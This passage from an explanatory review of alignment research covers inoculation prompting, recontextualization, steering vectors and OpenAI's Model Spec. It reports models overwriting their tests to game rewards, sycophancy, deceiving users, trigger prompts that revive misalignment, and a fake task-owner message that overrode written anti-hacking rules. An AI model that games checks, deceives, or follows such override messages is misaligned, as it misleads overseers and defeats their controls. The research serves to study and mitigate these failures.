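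Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more willing to deceive users and to frame a colleague. Those trained with one scored about the same on evaluations of this behavior as models that had never learned to hack. But a team at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested.

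### Results in reinforcement learning

Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the answers already exist. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so prompting it to hack also increases the amount of hacking in the training data.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on an arithmetic game. A model gets several numbers and must combine them to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It can edit both its solution and the file that checks that solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the arithmetic is right.

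The team first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in 1.2 percent of them. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96 percent of problems. The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with a passage added to the prompt explaining how to override the check. Two models cheated on nearly every problem with the passage in place and hardly ever when the team removed it.

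The model learned the game much less well. Its true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. This is unsurprising, because a model that overrides the check every time gets little practice at arithmetic. Two other remedies preserved more of its ability. One reduced the reward whenever the model tampered with a file. The other removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, which kept cheating near zero and brought the true reward to about 0.78, the highest of any method. Both remedies require someone to detect the cheating, while inoculation prompting only requires someone to describe it.

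*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports weaker results on other coding tasks. After training with an inoculation prompt, models still hacked between 23 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the test prompt. They also lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning normally adds, and with two of the four test prompts they did worse than the original model. The hacking rates varied widely between runs, and the paper promotes a rival method, but the loss of accuracy matches what happened in the arithmetic game.

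*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with penalties for detected hacks. It used a small Qwen3 model in two settings, one where the model could overwrite its tests and one where it earned part of its reward by flattering medical patients. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole. Africa and Holmes cite this work as evidence that inoculation prompting gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning. The near-total success in the arithmetic game may therefore depend on the game having a few obvious loopholes, one of which the prompt described exactly.

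### Recontextualization

Africa and Holmes describe recontextualization, a method that Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and developers then train it on those answers as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. Developers thus avoid asking the model to hack while it is writing its answers.

Suppose the model hacks in 5 of 100 answers under the strict prompt, and the grader rewards all five. The update associates those hacks with a prompt that allowed them. The other 95 answers are honest attempts, so the model also practices the task and learns to behave well even when it has permission to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the model might have hacked in 90 of the 100 answers.

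In a short online post, Kohonen argues that developers should prefer recontextualization, partly for this reason. Kohonen sees inoculation mainly as a way to stop bad lessons from spreading, and considers it poorly suited to preventing reward hacking itself.

The drawback is that the permissive prompt has to describe the right misbehaviour. Mallen points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues got their best results from very specific ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's hacks are ones that were already fairly likely under the prompt. But when the answers come from elsewhere, or from a different prompt as in recontextualization, a vague permission to cheat may not make the hack any more likely, so training on it would still change the model a lot.

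This brings back part of the specification problem, because developers must know what they want to prevent. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (Jose, 2026) found that complicated traits need detailed prompts. For one such trait, the only prompt that worked was based heavily on the instructions used to generate the data. Developers who know only that a dataset contains something undesirable could not write such a prompt.

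### Labelling the strength of the evaluation

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose describing the grader instead of the misbehaviour. Each training prompt includes a label for how reliable or biased the evaluation is, rather than for how well the answer scored. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

| Method | Prompt when the model writes its answers | Prompt during the update | Prompt in use |
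|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation in reinforcement learning | Permits or requests the hack | The same | Ordinary |
| Recontextualization | Discourages the hack | Permits the hack | Ordinary |
| Evaluation-conditioned reinforcement learning | Describes the actual evaluator | The same | Describes a stricter evaluator |

The method has had only two tests, which Harris and colleagues call intentionally small. In the first, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on slanted political articles, each labelled progressive or conservative, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Another model judged 65 percent of the results even-handed, compared with 50 percent after training without labels. The original model scored 82 percent, so the labels prevented some of the harm from the biased data, but the model was still less even-handed than before training.

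In the second test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, correcting the answer earned 1 and agreeing with it earned $s$, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that the label stated. After training, the label described an evaluator with $s = 0$. The model then agreed with 22 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 percent after training without labels. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label well, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

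This test was also easier than it may appear. If $s$ is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model without labels gains nothing by being honest. A model that reads the labels earns more by correcting the user whenever $s$ is below 1, which is about half the time, so the training had already rewarded honesty under the stricter labels. The problem is harder when every available grader rewards the same mistake, as might happen with work that no person can check.

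### Documents about reward hacking

Developers can also change what a model reads before reward training starts. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated two sets of documents, neither of which contained an example of a hack. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does.

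| Model | Hacking before | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying it never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in a series of test models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The effect was less consistent in the other models. The first set of documents also made Haiku try to overwrite its tests more often, but the rate rose only from 0.02 percent of cases to 0.09 percent. Realistic further training eliminated this increase and greatly weakened the other effects. The team presented the work as preliminary. The experiments used about 90 to 150 million tokens of documents, far more than a few stray articles would contribute.

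Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model with such documents. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended that view in debate. But when it then learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

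Other documents did shape what the model learned from hacking. They linked hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already make, and learning to hack then made the model's ethical answers more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one training environment, and a much larger set of documents might work better. Even so, their result is a reason not to judge this kind of training by asking the model what it believes.

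### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation ties a behaviour to a prompt, so similar prompts can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Every example had a system prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction had no such effect on the original model.

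In another experiment, the training data contained 90 harmless-looking answers that together matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated the behaviour in most runs, but repeating the instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the behaviour. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

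These experiments used answers that the model had not written itself. To make the training more like reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false trivia answers under an inoculation prompt and then trained it on them. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer caused misalignment. The exact prompt still caused it in about 12 percent of answers, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced this misalignment but did not eliminate it.

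*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. A prompt and its negation share most of their words, so they may produce similar states. Developers could measure this similarity to look for dangerous prompts that an ordinary safety test may not include.

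In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the triggers by adding good, or "clean", examples without the inoculation prompt. In their experiments, 5 percent of the examples were clean, and they repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training. Giving the clean examples varied ordinary prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour further. The method requires someone to identify some clean examples first.

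### The effect of any fixed prompt

Some of the apparent benefit may not depend on the prompt's content. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn to show all its new behaviour only after that sentence. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In some of their seven experiments, these prompts also suppressed what the model had learned.

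Useful lessons can disappear in the same way. In one experiment, a model was trained on playful answers in French, with an inoculation prompt that instructed it only to be playful. With a single fixed prompt, the model lost both traits in ordinary use. With thousands of rewordings of the prompt, it recovered most of its French and became only slightly more playful. In most of the other experiments, though, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

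Each result came from a single training run, so individual differences may be due to chance. The poor performance of Wichers's irrelevant instructions suggests that the prompt's content matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared relevant prompts with placebos and found that the relevant ones reduced misalignment further. The strongest relevant prompt reduced it from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less. Future tests need such placebos to show how much of an improvement comes from the request itself.

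### An invented word as the label

Anyone can type an English inoculation prompt into a finished model, so Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token that has no written form. They first taught a model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then labeled the bad examples with the token during fine-tuning, and deleted the token before the model was used.

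They tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. A Qwen model was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, labeled with an English sentence, and on some clean examples. It then gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when a user typed that sentence. When the invented token was used as the label instead, typing the English sentence produced misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time. The method also worked on a dataset of reward hacks, where the rates for Qwen were 14.7 percent with the English label and 1.6 percent with the invented token.

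The team had to teach the model what the token meant. When they skipped that step and gave the new token the same internal representation as the word "thing", typing "thing" brought back much of the behaviour in two of the models.

The trait is still in the model, and it returned when the researchers restored the token. Attackers with access to the model's weights could also search for prompts that had a similar effect. Such a search recovered much of the behaviour in one of the three models, about half as much in another and none in Qwen. A method called gradient routing stores what the model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters and then deletes those parameters, but this can also remove useful behaviour. On the sports data, one model trained this way added historical background, a desired habit, in only 13 percent of answers, compared with 89 percent with the invented token.

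The invented token did not help with sycophancy or harassment. After training with the token, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers to maths problems 27 percent of the time with no label in the prompt, compared with 18 percent after inoculation in English. Because the behaviour appears without the label, hiding the label can't prevent it. Suppressing agreement may also not be enough, since a useful model has to give the right answer too. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on a version of the same task designed to rule out shortcuts.

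## Steering by instructions and by internal activations

After training, a developer can still direct a model by giving it instructions or by changing its internal activations while it writes. Neither method needs a reward at the moment of use, but both rely on the model having already learned what words such as "honest" and "careful" mean.

### What an instruction carries that a formula leaves out

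Anything the designer leaves out of a reward function has no effect on the reward, so the mug robot's designer needed a term for every kind of damage. Someone instructing a language model can write "bring me the mug and don't make a mess" without mentioning coffee stains or wet paint, because the model was trained on text about many kinds of mess and can infer which ones a person would mind.

The result then depends on how the model fills in what the instructions leave out. If it reads them too literally, it may edit the tests when someone asks it to make the tests pass. In the experiments described earlier, plain requests not to cheat often failed to prevent this. A model can also interpret instructions too freely. Asked for the cheapest flight, it might decide that the user would be happier with a direct one and book that instead.

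OpenAI tries to rule out both errors in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

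*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's passage on how far a model should use its own judgement when interpreting instructions. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their later feelings as a decision they have made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself.

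Another rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a benchmark would have violated this rule.

### Why the document is long

Even a capable model needs more guidance than a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but intelligence can't settle which of two conflicting values should give way. A short goal would also leave those choices to the model, with no written rules for people to dispute or revise.

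The Spec therefore ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI sets some hard rules that nobody else can override, such as a ban on helping to make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them for fun. Within this ranking, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction.

The Spec also includes worked examples, mostly of cases near a difficult boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the approved answer, the model starts on the plan, and in the rejected one it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Mowshowitz thinks many of the examples added in October are too easy, because several principles support the same answer. A model can't learn from such examples what to do when the principles conflict, much as the program couldn't learn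 which of two goals to pursue from CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end.

### How reward training returns

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes one way to train a model to follow written safety policies. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model what the policies contain and how to reason about them. Reinforcement learning then improves that reasoning, using scores from a reward model that also has access to the policies.

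OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to test whether its models follow the Spec. It gives each response, along with the Spec, to another model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade. The company checked its grading rubrics by writing responses, having people label them as compliant or not, and seeing whether the grader agreed. When it didn't, staff looked for a mistake in the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label. Because all three can be wrong, the score is still a proxy for how well the models follow the Spec.

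Unlike a game score, this proxy can catch a violation that nobody listed, because the grader reads the rules as language. But the grader can also misread the rules, like the other model judges described earlier.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the latest version, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, as a reward-seeking model would.

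### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without using words. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, so moving an activation in a concept's direction should make that concept more prominent in the output.

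The simplest way to find a direction needs only two sets of texts, one that shows the wanted concept and one that doesn't. A developer runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept.

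Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first tracking politeness and the second tracking whether the text is in English. Polite English texts average (3, 5) and rude English texts average (1, 5). The difference between them is the vector (2, 0), which has no language component because both sets are in English. Adding this vector scaled by $\alpha = 0.5$ changes an activation of (1, 5) to (2, 5). If all the polite texts had been in French, adding the vector would also have changed the language.

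The choice of layer matters because a concept may be easier to separate from others at some layers than at others. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested every fourth layer of a model and chose layer 35, where the vector best distinguished reasoning that led to cheating from reasoning that rejected it. They compared the layers on transcripts they had not used to compute the vector.

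Developers usually choose $\alpha$ by trial. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one using half of their prompts and evaluated it on the other half. With every method, a larger strength made the answers less relevant to the user's request. At earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept more prominent up to a point and then less prominent. When $\alpha$ is too large, the activation is unlike anything the later layers learned to process, and the text can become incoherent.

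### Steering compared with prompting

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to find out whether steering works as well as simpler methods. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include each one in their answers. For each concept they had 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency.

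The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a model can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| A prompt written by another model | 0.89 |
| LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations | 0.74 |
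| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained steering vector | 0.54 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.17 |

The prompt did best, and its lead was larger on the larger model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labelled examples to break activations into thousands of separate features. Another program then names each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that this method scored close to LoRA when they used labelled data to select and name the features. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong feature.

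Detecting a concept was much easier than producing it, and a direction can reliably track a concept without having much influence on what the model does. The difference between averages ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94 percent of the time. A linear probe, a direction trained to detect the concept, did equally well, but it scored only 0.10 when Wu and colleagues used it for steering.

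The benchmark favours prompting in one respect, since a request to mention a bridge is easy to write and unlikely to be refused. Wu and colleagues also note that their list of concepts leans towards particular words and misses more abstract ideas. The result could be different for behaviours that persist even when the prompt tells the model to stop.

### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. As Lambert explains, their procedure requires only a plain-language description of a trait. It generates the contrasting examples automatically, then subtracts one set's average activations from the other's. Developers can subtract the resulting vector to suppress the trait, or monitor how strongly activations point along it.

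Developers can also add a trait's vector while fine-tuning a model on data that shows the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. This is inoculation prompting with a vector in place of the prompt. "Persona Vectors" recommends it because it preserves scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested that recommendation in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught it either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). This raised the measured traits from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. They then repeated the training with the vector added at strengths of up to 3.

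| Model | Sycophancy at strength 3 | Hallucination at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 70% |

MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points and the text stayed coherent, but most of each trait usually remained. Subtracting the vector from the original models while they wrote reduced both traits to below 6 percent, but this was an easier task because those models had never had the harmful training. At the greatest strength, the subtraction also cut the coherence of Llama's answers in the hallucination test to 40 percent.

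The vectors also changed behaviour unrelated to the traits they were named for. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the hallucination vector reduced compliance from 72 to 4 percent on the smaller Qwen model and from 61 to 22 percent on Llama. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that the vector partly counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised Llama's compliance from 8 to 12 percent, and the larger Qwen model did better on one safety test but clearly worse on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones show that a developer can't judge a vector only by its effect on the intended trait and on exam scores.

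*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract a persona vector for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked. The paper argues that a set of persona vectors is better understood as a description of which traits training has encouraged than as a set of controls for adjusting them.

### Steering against reward hacking

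Meek and colleagues tested steering on cheating, a behavior developers want to remove. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating. The model worked as an agent for up to 120 turns, and a typical run took about three hours and 80,000 tokens.

They started with 103 transcripts, 42 of which ended in a successful hack, and used 24 of those 42 to find a steering vector. Another model marked the sentences in which Qwen planned a hack and those in which it decided against one. The difference between the two kinds of sentence gave a hacking direction.

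Besides adding a fixed vector, they tried capping, which acts only when an activation goes too far in the hacking direction. If $v$ has length 1 and $p$ is the distance that $h$ extends along it, capping replaces $h$ with

$$h - \max(0,\, p-\tau)\,v$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. With a limit of 2, a distance of 5 falls to 2 and a distance of 1 stays the same. The team had noticed that brief spikes along this direction predicted a hack better than the average did, and capping removes only the spikes.

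They also trained a vector directly, freezing the model and adjusting the vector to make 108 hacking sentences less likely and honest replacements such as "I should not cheat here" more likely. For comparison, they put a page of written rules against reward hacking in the prompt of an unsteered model. For some of the steering strengths they tried, the table gives results for 60 attempts at impossible tasks and 60 at the original, solvable versions.

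| Method | Hacked | Submitted honest work | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Difference vector, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference vector, added at −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained vector, capped at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Trained vector, added at 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

With 60 attempts, a true hack rate of up to about 4 percent could still produce zero hacks, and a measured solve rate could easily be 9 points too high or too low. The data therefore don't show that steering made the model better at programming, but they suggest that most versions did little harm to its programming, with the capped trained vector as a possible exception.

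The written rules did about as well as most of the vectors. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are easier to defeat than steering, and they tested this by adding a short message, supposedly from the task owner, saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that any rule preventing this did not apply. The model went back to hacking at close to its original rate, even though the written rules had told it to treat any such instruction as void. This is a serious weakness in the written rules, but the experiment doesn't establish that steering is more robust, because the team did not report how the steered models responded to the same message.

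The vectors worked less well outside programming. On 309 prompts from a collection of reward hacks in ordinary language, the unsteered model hacked 42 percent of the time. Subtracting the difference vector reduced this to 28 percent without producing more garbled answers. A vector trained with replacement sentences better suited to these prompts reduced it to 6 percent, but the share of garbled answers rose from 4 to 11 percent. The team also had to choose new steering strengths, using another 91 prompts.

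The hacking direction also reflected how ready the model was to finish. A model that declines to hack usually does so just before submitting its work, so the sentences about declining also expressed a readiness to finish. Subtracting the vector therefore made the model both more honest and more inclined to stop and submit. Honesty and stopping go together on these tasks, but a push to finish early could do harm on a task that the model could solve with more effort.

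### Selecting a goal the model already represents

*Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) makes a general case for methods of this kind. In reinforcement learning, designers try to build a representation of what people want by rewarding behaviour associated with it. Herd proposes that designers instead let a system learn about the world by any effective method, then choose its goals from the representations it has formed. They could then select a complicated concept such as honesty without having to create it through rewards.

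Herd groups three existing proposals under this idea: Steve Byrnes's plan for agents trained by reinforcement learning, John Wentworth's suggestion to redirect a search process that might develop inside a predictive network, and giving goals in ordinary language to an agent built on a language model. Herd claims that the approach avoids some, but not all, of the difficulties of reward training.

Some evidence supports the premise that usable representations exist before a model is trained by reward. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from two families of models at different points in pretraining, and the early vectors generally still steered the finished instruction-following models. In one of the two, Apertus-8B, early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy still worked well. Vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no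 effect on the finished model, so a representation that appears early can still change a good deal later.

Choosing a steering vector is difficult because someone has to supply examples, and the vector will mix any two concepts that coincide in all of them. Suppose a developer collects answers that raters judged honest, but a confident tone sometimes fooled the raters. The average will then point partly towards sounding confident. The developer can fix this only by adding examples where honesty and confidence don't occur together, which requires anticipating the difference, as designing a reward does.

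Selecting examples for a steering vector has an advantage over reward training because mistakes are less likely to be exploited. Reward training searches for behaviour that scores well, so it tends to find any gap between the score and the intention. Subtracting one average of activations from another involves no search, so a few bad examples shift the vector only a little. This advantage shrinks as developers search for a better result, by testing many layers and strengths against a judge or by training the vector itself.

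Meek's experiment shows that a more effective vector may be harder to interpret. When the team translated the difference vector into the words it most promoted, the hacking end gave "trick" and "disguised", which a person could check. The trained vector that eliminated hacking in the tests had the best results in the table, but it gave mostly digits and fragments of code, and nobody could read what it represented.

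Even a correctly identified concept might not work as a goal. In AxBench, probes could detect concepts but could hardly steer the model's answers towards them. Meek and colleagues also had the steered model write stories in which a character faces an awkward question. Steering towards hacking made the characters lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest overall. But job applicants with inflated résumés lied in 14 of 20 stories without steering and in 18 of 20 with the strongest steering away from hacking. With so few stories, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to test a vector in situations unlike those used to produce it.

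Developers who instruct a model to "be honest" don't need to find a vector for honesty, because the model connects the words with what it has learned about honesty. But the model must also be willing to follow the instruction, and developers train this willingness partly by reward. A reward-seeking model could understand the instruction perfectly and still be honest only where it expected a grader to check.
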